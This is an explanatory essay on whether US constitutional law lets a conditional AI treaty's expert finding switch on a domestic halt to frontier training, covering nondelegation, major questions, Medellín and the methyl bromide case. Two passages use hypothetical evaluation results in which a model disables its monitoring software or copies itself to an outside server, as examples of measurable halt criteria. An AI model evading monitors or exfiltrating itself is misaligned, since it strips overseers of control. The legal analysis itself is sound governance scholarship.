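# Constitutional limits on letting an international body switch on domestic legal obligations

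## How can an international body switch on a domestic legal obligation?

A conditional AI treaty is a proposed type of international agreement in which states promise now to halt frontier AI training, the computation that produces the most capable models, if an international expert body later finds that the risk has become unacceptable. This finding, called the trigger, could come years after the states accept the obligation. No states have yet concluded such a treaty, but detailed proposals exist, and they face a constitutional problem that has little to do with AI. Private companies train most frontier models, so a halt achieves little until it legally binds them, and constitutions restrict who may make law. This raises the question of whether a legislature may approve the halt in advance and let people outside the state activate it.

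A trigger lets states consent to a halt before the danger appears. They could instead wait and agree on a halt once it does, but that would be slower. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A halt added by amendment would therefore need fresh consent from each government, when a government with a lead in AI might have the most to lose by giving it.

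### From treaty to company

A treaty must go through several legal steps before it can lead to obligations for a company in, say, California. Governments first negotiate a text and sign it. Signing a major treaty usually does not commit a state to perform it, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state gives its binding consent later, through an international act called ratification. In the United States, the President ratifies after the Senate gives its advice and consent. In Germany, parliament consents through a statute, the approval act. The treaty then enters into force as its text provides, and from then on the parties must perform it in good faith.

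At this stage a company usually has no new duty, because the parties to the treaty are states. The legislature has to pass an implementing statute, which turns the state's promise into a rule for people and firms. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites two American precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations under it. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban substances that deplete the ozone layer. A halt law would be the equivalent national statute for AI, making a treaty's training halt binding on companies.

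In the last two steps, an official uses the statute to order a particular company to stop a particular training run, and the company faces a penalty, such as a fine or prosecution, if it disobeys. A company that wants to keep training can contest the order or the penalty in court. Its lawyers will look for a legal defect in any earlier step, including the way the legislature let an outside body trigger the obligation.

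US courts apply some treaty rules without an implementing statute, and American lawyers call these rules self-executing. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a treaty is binding domestic law only if Congress has passed statutes to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified it on that basis. The treaty's wording matters a great deal. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments of the International Court of Justice, and the justices read that phrase as a promise of future action by the political branches. The AI proposals contain similar promises, such as each state's promise to prohibit large training runs. An American court would very probably look for a statute before enforcing one of them against a company.

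### An obligation on the state is not an obligation on the company

*Medellín* also shows that an obligation under international law may not bind domestic courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated a treaty by failing to inform 51 named Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then stated in a memorandum that state courts should give effect to the judgment. A Texas court dismissed the application of one of the 51, José Medellín, under its own procedural rules, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. Although the judgment bound the United States under international law, it did not bind Texas courts, and the President could not make it do so alone, because turning such an obligation into domestic law is Congress's job.

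The United States therefore had an obligation to Mexico that Texas courts did not have to carry out. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The same rule would apply if the trigger for a halt occurred, a company sued, and a national court struck down the halt law as unconstitutional. The company could resume training, but the state would be in breach towards every other party and could not plead its own constitution in defence.

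Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state argue that its consent to a treaty was invalid from the start, but only if that consent was a "manifest" violation of an internal rule of fundamental importance on the competence to conclude treaties. Constitutional limits on delegation do not fit this exception well, because an objection that the legislature gave away too much power usually challenges the statute or the later finding, not the state's competence to ratify. A constitutional limit on what parliament may consent to fits better, but a violation is hard to call manifest when a country's own lawyers disagree about whether it occurred.

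The mismatch matters to treaty partners as well as to the state whose law fails. A government that halts its own companies wants to know that the other country's halt will survive a lawsuit. If a court strikes that halt down, the other country's laboratories can lawfully keep working under domestic law while its partner's stay idle, and the partner can complain only of a breach of treaty.

### What the AI proposals would delegate

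The proposal closest to a pure trigger is in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). It would set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training, above which a model needs close oversight. The paper gives no figure of its own, but the proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Institutes or other public bodies would also evaluate each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes find a model's risk unacceptable, the member states are to make sure that its developer pauses work on it. The states keep ultimate responsibility for enforcement.

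The abstract of the same paper goes further and describes an international network of institutes with "authority to pause development". Under that wording, the institutes' decision itself stops the training, whereas under the earlier wording a government receives a finding and acts on it. This is a large difference to a constitutional lawyer, though a policy reader may see the two as interchangeable.

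The power to revise a technical threshold has precedents. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gave it to the EU AI Office, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave it to the Secretary of Commerce, and a vetoed Californian bill would have given it to a state agency. All three belong to the same political system as the rule they could revise. The treaty would instead give the power to a network in which each country's institute is only one member.

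A finding of unacceptable risk is also less precise than a threshold. The paper treats model evaluation as an immature science and cites the UK institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions well falls short of helping a novice build a weapon. The institutes would therefore have to interpret ambiguous evidence and then decide how much risk is too much, a value judgement that legislatures normally expect to make.

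The other main text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably be catastrophic. The agreement would require each state to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, both its own and those of any entity in its jurisdiction. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that level by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would have no oversight.

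The Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body, may change these limits immediately where inaction poses a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which an Executive Council must approve it. The technical body may also order a pause to an approved training run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The draft does not specify whether such an order goes to the company or to its government, which a national court would want to know.

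The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The United States could therefore prevent any emergency change from lasting more than thirty days, and perhaps end one sooner, since each member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions. Germany would have no seat and therefore no such protection. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the council has fifteen members and decides these matters by majority, so the United States could be outvoted and still have to change what its companies may do. The choice between a veto and a majority determines whether a state's elected government retains any say after ratification.

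Scher and colleagues want an immediate ban rather than a conditional halt, for three reasons. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive measures. And delay lets AI chips spread to places where inspectors will struggle to find them. Their text is still relevant here because the power to lower a limit has the same legal structure as a trigger. If the Director-General lowers the limit, every party must prohibit training runs that were previously permitted.

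### Three ways to write the halt law

To compare the alternatives, suppose that a treaty sets up a network of AI safety institutes, and that under a member state's halt law, a finding of unacceptable risk by the network stops all training above 10^26 FLOP, with heavy fines for companies that continue. This goes further than Scholefield, Martin and Barten, who would pause only the model that the institutes had examined, and is closer to the other draft's power to pause a class of runs. The difference matters because an order about one model resembles a permit refusal, which agencies issue every day, whereas a halt to all training above a threshold is a general rule of the kind parliaments make.

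The legislature could write this law as a direct trigger that prohibits training above 10^26 FLOP whenever a finding by the network is in force. If the network published its finding in the evening, a company that continued its run the next morning would be breaking the law, even though no minister, agency or parliament in its country had acted. This is the fastest design, and it corresponds to the "authority to pause" in the abstract of the 2025 paper.

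Under a confirmed trigger, the finding goes to a national official, who issues the halt order. If the statute says the official *must* issue the order, the official does little more than sign it, and a sceptical judge may regard the arrangement as a direct trigger with an extra step. If the official *may* issue it, the decision is a national one, but the official can refuse and put the state in breach of the treaty. The 2025 paper recommends that states ensure the pause, which fits either version.

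Under a default ban, the legislature itself prohibits training above 10^26 FLOP from the day the statute takes effect, and a finding by the network that training has become safe enough lifts the prohibition. The outside body can then only remove a burden that elected representatives imposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft comes close to this, since it bans training above a fixed level and lets the technical body grant exemptions, but it also lets the Director-General tighten the limit, which would add a burden. The political drawback of a default ban is that legislators must vote for it at once, and the conditional treaty appeals to many of its supporters because it avoids that vote.

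### The democratic objection

Under a direct trigger, a company that has to stop finds its investment frozen and its managers facing penalties because of a decision by experts whom nobody in the country elected or can dismiss. The experts applied a standard, unacceptable risk, that the legislature never defined. The members who voted for the treaty may have left office long before. Even if voters replace the entire parliament, the halt continues until the experts change their minds. If the new parliament repeals the halt law, the state breaks its treaty and has no excuse under Article 27. A domestic regulator with the same power would at least answer to a legislature that could question its head, cut its budget or overrule it by statute.

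The American and German legal systems have worked on this problem most closely. American courts ask whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever decides how or when a law applies. The German Federal Constitutional Court holds parliament to a "responsibility for integration", a duty to keep control of how the powers it has transferred develop.

One reply is that elected representatives did decide. They debated the halt, set the level of compute and the penalties, and chose the condition that would trigger the law. The outside body only reports that the condition has occurred. This argument is convincing when the condition is a plain fact, such as whether a laboratory has completed a run above 10^26 FLOP. It is much less convincing when the condition is that risk has become unacceptable, because the body's experts must then settle the question on which legislators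 might have disagreed most.

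## May Congress pass a law that takes effect only when someone else makes a finding?

Congress has written laws of this kind since the 1790s, and the Supreme Court has upheld them since 1813. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative powers to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving them to anyone else. A law that depends on a finding can satisfy the doctrine if Congress has already decided what will happen and has told the finder what to look for. The second condition is harder for an AI halt to meet. An official who reports whether France has stopped interfering with American ships isn't making policy, but one who reports whether a risk has become unacceptable may well be.

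### Laws that waited for a finding

The first case arose from the Napoleonic Wars. Congress had restricted British shipping and let the restrictions lapse. It then passed a law reviving them if the President found and proclaimed that France had stopped violating America's neutral commerce. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), a trader whose cargo the government had seized argued that this law gave the President legislative power. The justices rejected the argument in a few lines. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, an annotated guide to the Constitution, recounts that they saw no reason why Congress should not revive a statute "either expressly or conditionally". Congress had written the restrictions itself and left the President only to determine and announce whether France had changed its conduct.

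*Field v. Clark* (1892) extended the idea to a finding that required judgment. The Tariff Act of 1890 admitted certain goods duty-free, but it directed the President to suspend that treatment for any country whose own duties on American products he deemed unequal and unreasonable. The Court upheld the law because Congress had passed many similar trade laws since the founding and had itself fixed the duties that would apply during a suspension. The majority thought the President had discretion only over how long the suspension lasted. This understated his discretion, since he also had to decide whether a foreign tariff was unreasonable.

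In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President change a rule as well as activate it. The Tariff Act of 1922 set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, and let the President raise or lower it to equalise production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress does not give away legislative power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the other person to follow. Equalising costs was such a principle, and the Act limited any change to half the original duty.

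*Currin v. Wallace* (1939) comes closest of these cases to an outside trigger, because private citizens activated the rule. Under the Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935, the Secretary of Agriculture could designate auction markets where nobody could sell tobacco without federal inspection, but only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum agreed. Warehouse operators and auctioneers objected that the growers were making law for them. The Court replied that Congress had made the law and had withheld it from each market until the growers there approved it.

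*Currin* helps defenders of a trigger because the growers who decided whether a rule would bind others held no federal office, and their vote expressed a preference rather than a fact in the ordinary sense. But the case only weakly supports letting foreign experts stop an industry, since the growers lived under the same Congress as everyone else and could activate only a modest inspection scheme.

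### The two statutes that failed

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under the nondelegation doctrine, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Both rulings concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central New Deal law.

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Act let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced in excess of state quotas. The power was narrow, and Congress had defined the product exactly. The Court struck it down because Congress had given no guidance on whether or when to use it, and had not required the President to make a finding first. In *Schechter Poultry*, the Act let the President approve codes of fair competition drafted by industry groups for any trade, or write the codes himself. Congress had offered only general aims, such as rehabilitating industry,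 which left him with "virtually unfettered" discretion. The Act also did not require the hearings and findings that agencies normally have to provide, and later courts have used this to distinguish it from laws they upheld.

*Panama Refining* is the more useful warning for a halt law, because it shows that a statute can specify exactly what the President may stop and still fail for not saying when. A statute that let the President halt training above 10^26 FLOP "to carry out the treaty", and added nothing more, would come close to having the same defect. Requiring a substantive finding would avoid it.

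### How much guidance Congress must give

The Supreme Court set out the modern version of Taft's test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Judges ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency that defines a technical term for grain elevators needs little guidance, while one whose decisions affect the entire national economy needs much more.

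The case concerned a charge on telephone bills. Since 1996, federal law has required telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for people and institutions the market might neglect. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the carriers' rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by their expected revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to its customers. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that the rate should be zero because Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap and had therefore given away its power to tax. A federal appeals court ruled in its favour.

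The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in June 2025, and also allowed the FCC to take advice from a private company on the figures. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, declined to require a numerical limit on what the FCC could collect. Under such a rule, a law with a $5 trillion cap would pass even though the cap would hardly restrain the FCC, while a law with tight limits in words would fail. The statute required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which Kagan read as a ceiling as well as a floor, so the FCC may not raise far more than is needed.

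The meaning of "sufficient" depends on what the money is for, so Kagan looked at the rest of the statute. It named the beneficiaries: rural and other high-cost areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It also let the FCC subsidise a service only if most residential customers already subscribed to it, if it was affordable, and if it was essential to education, public health or public safety. Together, the limits on beneficiaries and services made the delegation lawful.

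One part of the ruling directly helps the AI proposals. Congress had described universal service as an "evolving" level of service, which the FCC would redefine as technology advanced. The challengers thought this let the agency rewrite its own mandate. Kagan thought an evolving definition was nearly inevitable, since a law that promised every home a landline would be obsolete by now. She also reasoned that the criteria for choosing services stayed the same while the services changed. A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Congress could probably let an agency revise the threshold if the statute fixed the purpose that each revision must serve.

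Older cases were even more permissive. The Court has upheld powers to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". According to Justia, Congress need not specify how hazardous is too hazardous, even in schemes that reach the whole economy.

In the running example, a finding of unacceptable risk stops all training above 10^26 FLOP. If the Secretary of Commerce made that finding, the experts' nationality would not complicate the analysis. The Secretary would have less discretion than the FCC, which chooses services and sums of money every quarter, because Congress would have fixed the conduct, the threshold and the penalty and left the Secretary one decision. But a halt could affect the whole economy, so judges would expect fuller guidance. A statute that defined loss of control, listed the evidence to consider and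 required published reasons would very probably pass the current test.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" might also pass without a definition, given what the Court has accepted before, but the law would be harder to defend. The experts could not repair it later by publishing their own definition, because in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) the Court refused to let an agency cure an unlawful delegation by adopting a narrow reading of its own powers. Congress would have to enact the definition itself, though it could copy one the experts had already written.

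### The stricter test in Gorsuch's dissents

Several justices think this test is too weak. The main statement of the alternative is Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration duties applied to sex offenders convicted before its passage. Under Gorsuch's approach, Congress could set the policy and leave others to fill in the details. It could also give the executive certain non-legislative tasks, particularly where the President already has constitutional powers. And it could make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds, if the statute identifies those facts and the criteria for judging them, and Congress has made the policy judgment itself.

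The stricter test therefore leaves some room for a trigger, since it expressly allows for conditional laws. Dissenting again in *Consumers' Research*, Gorsuch wrote approvingly of *J.W. Hampton*, in which the President could change the duty only within numerical limits and only if he found specific facts. In his dissent, Gorsuch applied the existing test because the challengers had not asked for a new one, but he applied it more severely than the majority did. He argued that the taxing power is so important that Congress must normally set the rate, or perhaps at least a cap.

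Gorsuch also doubted that the FCC's criteria restrained it. Weighing so many competing factors, he wrote, was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. He noted that the fund's spending had nearly doubled after inflation between 1998 and 2024. Kagan replied that several programmes were only starting in 1998, and that measured from 1999, spending had risen from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her baseline seems fairer, but Gorsuch's underlying worry still holds, because a finder with many vague criteria can justify almost any answer. A panel weighing the benefits of AI against every possible danger would be in that position.

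In Gorsuch's view, even an absurdly high cap would have some value, because members of Congress would have to defend it to their voters. The same reasoning favours a halt law with a specific threshold over one that lets the experts choose what to stop. It also counts against a standard like "unacceptable risk", because members could vote for those words without telling voters how much risk they would accept.

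The stricter test is two votes short of a majority, since only Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined Gorsuch's 2025 dissent. Chief Justice John Roberts had joined the *Gundy* dissent but sided with Kagan in 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had earlier seemed receptive to a stronger doctrine, wrote separately to defend the existing test. But a halt law might wait years for its first finding, and the justices on the Court at that time will decide the case of the company that sues.

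### Would a treaty halt count as foreign affairs?

Kavanaugh added that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the President has his own constitutional powers. Gorsuch agreed that delegations in foreign affairs raise fewer problems. The *Harvard Law Review* comment infers from these passages that both might uphold broad delegations in that field.

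Supporters of a halt would like to rely on a 1794 law that let the President's judgement of danger stop a whole industry. Congress authorized him to lay an embargo on all ships in American ports whenever he thought the public safety required it, but only while Congress was not in session. Kavanaugh cites the law as evidence that Congress has delegated broadly from the start. Gorsuch reconciles it with his narrower account by treating embargoes as a historically executive power, which would mean that Congress delegated no legislative power.

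A treaty halt would partly concern foreign affairs, since its purpose is to keep an agreement with other governments. But the usual reason for leniency in foreign affairs is that Congress is adding to powers the President already has, and it is doubtful that the President has any peacetime power of his own to forbid an American company to run computations on American soil. Justice Gorsuch made this distinction in a footnote in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about emergency tariffs. He wrote that even if the doctrine should be looser where the President's own powers are involved, that is no reason to loosen it where all the President's authority comes from Congress.

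In his dissent in the tariff case, Thomas would apply the nondelegation doctrine only to rules under which the government may take life, liberty or property. He regards importing as a privilege outside that category, so Congress could let the President set tariffs as he liked. But the doctrine would apply to a halt that exposed an American laboratory's managers to prosecution for what they did with their own computers. Thomas, the justice most willing to give the President discretion over trade, could therefore be among the strictest about a halt. On the same reasoning, import restrictions on AI chips would be easier to delegate than a ban on using chips already in the country.

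### Why an old statute would not be enough

A President who wanted to honour a trigger might rely on an existing statute instead of asking Congress for a new one. The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authorisation from Congress before it exercises a power of great economic and political significance. Unlike the nondelegation doctrine, which limits the power Congress may delegate, the major questions doctrine governs how courts interpret statutes.

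In the leading cases, the government lost even though the words of the statute could be stretched to cover what it did. A power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let the Secretary of Education cancel $430 billion of debt. A power to ensure safe working conditions did not support a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, and a power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency move the country away from coal. A judge would see an order for every frontier laboratory to stop training in much the same way if it relied on a law written before large language models existed.

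*Learning Resources* tested the doctrine on an emergency law. In 2025 President Donald Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on nearly all imports, at one point reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

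The six justices reached this result for different reasons. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes because claims of emergency are an easy pretext for taking power from Congress. He also rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. Roberts's statements about exceptions therefore lack a majority. The Court did not decide the nondelegation question, although Gorsuch thought the government's reading of the statute would also raise acute nondelegation problems.

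The doctrine has wider support than that vote suggests. Kavanaugh, whose dissent Thomas and Alito joined, called the doctrine important and objected mainly to its use in foreign affairs. So six justices accept it in some form for domestic matters, and a halt on American companies would be largely domestic.

The 1977 Act fits a halt better than it fits a tariff in one way, because it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and Kavanaugh observed that even the majority accepts that it authorises embargoes. But the Act reaches only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. To stop a training run in California, government lawyers would have to point to such an interest, perhaps through the laboratory's foreign shareholders. Judges who would not read the power to regulate imports as authorising a tariff are unlikely to read a clause about foreign property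 as authorising a shutdown of domestic AI research.

A new halt law with a clear authorisation would answer the major questions objection. Gorsuch has noted that such rules of interpretation cannot help when Congress gives its power away openly. That would leave the nondelegation doctrine, and whether the halt law survives it would depend on what the finding means.

### Is "unacceptable risk" a fact or a policy judgment?

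"Unacceptable risk of loss of control" combines several judgements. Suppose evaluators test a new model 100 times, and in three trials it disables the software monitoring it. That result is a fact another laboratory could check. Estimating from it whether the chance of disaster over the next year is one in ten or one in a thousand requires a forecast, on which informed people could differ greatly. Deciding whether a one in a thousand chance justifies stopping an industry is a question of values, which experts in machine learning have no special claim to answer.

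Under the current test, Congress may leave some policy judgment to whoever makes the finding. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that any official who carries out a law must make some policy judgments, so the dispute over delegation is about how much judgment Congress may leave to them. For example, the President in *Field* had to decide which foreign tariffs were unreasonable, and an agency that sets a "requisite" air standard has to decide how much illness to tolerate.

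The stricter test would require Congress to make the value judgement itself. If the statute's only standard is "unacceptable", whoever makes the finding decides how much danger Americans must accept, and the three justices who dissented in 2025 would probably consider that legislation.

Congress could put a probability in the statute, so that the halt begins when the annual chance of losing control exceeds, say, one in a thousand. Congress would then decide how much risk is acceptable and leave only the forecast to the panel. But no experiment can measure such a probability, and a panel could adjust its assumptions to get the result it wanted. The threshold might restrain the panel no more than Kagan's $5 trillion cap would restrain the FCC. It would at least show voters how much risk their representatives had accepted.

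A measurable criterion is more likely to survive a court challenge. For example, Congress could halt training above 10^26 FLOP if any model copies itself to an outside server without permission in more than five of 100 trials of a test described in the statute. This criterion resembles the cost comparison in *J.W. Hampton*. A judge could check whether the result occurred, and a company could anticipate the halt. The law would very probably pass the stricter legal test as well as the current one, again assuming an American official makes the finding.

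A test that Congress wrote today might also fail to stop the danger. Scholefield and colleagues regard the science of evaluating models as immature, and the test could be useless by the time anyone needed it. A developer could train a model to pass it. Or the threat could take a form that no legislator had listed, and the experts might all want a halt but have no legal power to trigger one.

The reasoning in *Consumers' Research* suggests a compromise in which Congress names the dangerous abilities and the failure rate it will tolerate, and lets the experts replace the tests as models change. The current legal test would easily allow this. Under the stricter legal test, the government would argue that choosing how to test models only fills in details, and a company would answer that whoever writes the test can decide whether a model fails it. The government probably has the stronger argument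 if the statute describes each ability closely, but the company does if the experts may add new abilities to the list.

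## Do US courts treat the decisions of treaty bodies as law?

American courts have so far declined to treat the decisions of treaty bodies as law that binds people in the United States. They did so by reading the treaty or statute narrowly, which let them avoid ruling on whether Congress could give such decisions legal force. A direct trigger would give legal force in the United States to a finding by an international network of AI safety institutes, and a well-drafted one would require courts to decide that question.

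The closest case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide that growers inject into soil before planting.

### The methyl bromide case

Congress wrote the terms of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, into the Clean Air Act in 1990. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. They did this through an adjustment, which changes the Protocol without formal amendment and ratification. Congress responded by ordering the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to end use of methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Because that date was fixed, members of Congress could read the timetable before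 they voted, and a later tightening by the parties would not have carried over into the provision.

Some growers had no comparable substitute for the pesticide, so the Protocol allowed production to continue "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit the level" necessary for uses they agreed were critical. The Clean Air Act let the EPA exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". Together, the two clauses seemed to let an annual meeting of governments decide how much of the pesticide American growers could use.

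For 2005, the US government asked for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide across sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and granted 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also said that each country "should ensure" that it applied criteria they had agreed in 1997. Under those criteria, a country should permit new production only where stocks were insufficient, and only after taking every feasible step to minimise use.

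The EPA then authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the American stockpile was apparently at least as large as the entire critical-use allowance for the year. It also let other users draw on the stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that the parties' decisions were binding American law because the statute bound the EPA to the Protocol, and the Protocol left exemptions to the parties.

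The D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRDC, holding that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Randolph found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that the decisions would bind domestic courts. He reasoned that the parties had filled gaps in the Protocol rather than interpreted it, because its text did not mention any conditions about stocks or minimising use. He called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce even in an ordinary contract. If the United States signed a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, he argued, and the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American speed limits had changed. He also noted that the other parties had not accused the United States of non-compliance, and inferred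 that they too saw the decisions as commitments to be enforced through negotiation.

### The holding and the constitutional warning

Lawyers attacking a direct trigger would probably quote a different passage. Randolph wrote that if the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking authority to an international body or allowed governments to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He thought this would raise serious questions under the nondelegation doctrine and the separation of powers. But he cited those questions as a reason to read the statute differently, and wrote that the court did not need to confront them. Judges often interpret statutes to avoid constitutional doubts, which leaves those doubts unresolved.

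In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards called the holding "precise and limited" and rested it on two points: the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in domestic courts, and the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term in it. Neither point depends on the Constitution. He added that the court had not decided what happens when the United States accepts both an obligation and an international tribunal's power to settle disputes about it. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, likewise found no direct holding that Congress cannot delegate policy authority abroad. However, it considered delegating to an entity outside US law and unresponsive to American voters very different from delegating to a domestic agency.

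The ruling shows a risk in drafting a halt law. If the statute told the Secretary of Commerce to regulate training "consistently with the treaty", a court could hold that the treaty's text bound the Secretary but the network's findings did not. A company could then keep training after a finding, and a campaign group that sued to enforce the finding would lose, as the NRDC did.

A statute that named the finding and attached a prohibition to it would be harder to read this way. Randolph wrote that side agreements made after ratification are not the law of the land "without congressional action". He did not say whether Congress could act before the side agreement existed, as it would with a direct trigger, or only afterwards.

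### Was the text unclear?

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticises the court for avoiding the plain language of the Protocol and the statute. The Protocol gave the parties power to create exemptions, and the statute required the EPA to stay consistent with the Protocol. According to the note, delegating the same power to a domestic body would arguably have caused no difficulty.

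Randolph gives a partial reply in his opinion. The Protocol let the parties decide the *level* of use, and the EPA had stayed within that level. The NRDC relied on further conditions that are not in the treaty. This is a good answer to the NRDC's claim, but it doesn't justify such a broad holding. If none of the parties' decisions are law, the limit of 8,942 tonnes isn't law either, even though the treaty expressly let the parties set it.

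Duncan Hollis, who was a lawyer for the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, made a similar complaint in *NRDC v. EPA*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris. He had never heard anyone there suggest that the decisions would have no legal force, and he feared that the EPA could now ignore the limits without legal consequences. He pointed out that the other parties might have stayed silent only because they thought the EPA had complied. He mainly objected that the court had considered just two possibilities, a political commitment or a rule enforceable in domestic courts. A decision can also bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in US courts, as World Trade Organization rulings do.

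In a comment on the Opinio Juris post, John Knox agreed with Hollis but saw why the court might have avoided this middle option. The EPA had to act consistently with the Protocol, so a decision that bound the country under the Protocol would seem to bind the agency too. Knox also asked what the court would do with an adjustment. Under the Protocol, adjustments "shall be binding on all Parties", and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include them. A judge could hardly call an adjustment a political commitment, and would have to face the constitutional question.

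This matters for the AI proposals because a technical body's power to lower a compute limit resembles the power to make an adjustment. If a treaty made such changes binding and Congress defined the treaty to include them, a court could not easily rely on the methyl bromide ruling to avoid the issue.

### What must Congress say?

The U.S. Supreme Court used Hollis's middle category in *Medellín*, where a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States but not the Texas courts. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the United Nations Charter, which lets a state take another state's failure to obey such a judgment to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He inferred that the President and the Senate had kept the option of not complying, and that automatic enforcement would remove it. He also observed that nobody in the case had identified a country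 that treats these judgments as binding in its own courts.

Roberts expected countries to say so clearly if they wanted the judgments to have domestic effect. In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* (2009), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, reads the case as setting a clear-statement rule, under which the political branches must say explicitly that an international body's decisions will have domestic force. He thinks this was stricter than the test the justices had applied to other treaties, and attributes the difference to the loss of democratic control when an outside body makes the decision.

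A clear statement may be hard to obtain in a treaty. As Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent, countries have different rules about whether treaties take effect domestically, so negotiators have little reason to agree on a clause that suits American courts. Congress could avoid this by putting the statement in the halt law. For example, the law could bar anyone from continuing a training run above 10^26 FLOP while a published finding of the network is in force.

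That sentence would very probably satisfy *Medellín*. It would also rule out Randolph's way of avoiding the constitutional question, because nobody could read it as a mere political commitment. The more clearly Congress writes a direct trigger, the more certain it is that a court will have to decide whether Congress had the power to enact it.

The U.S. Supreme Court left only hints on that question. Roberts wrote that a promise to abide by an international adjudication can be a treaty obligation like any other, provided that it is consistent with the Constitution. That condition leaves the constitutional issue open. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* reports that Justice Scalia asked at oral argument whether the President and Senate together could take away the Court's power to decide what the country's treaty obligations are. His doubt applies more to a foreign tribunal than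 to a network of AI evaluators, who would assess a model and leave interpreting the treaty to others.

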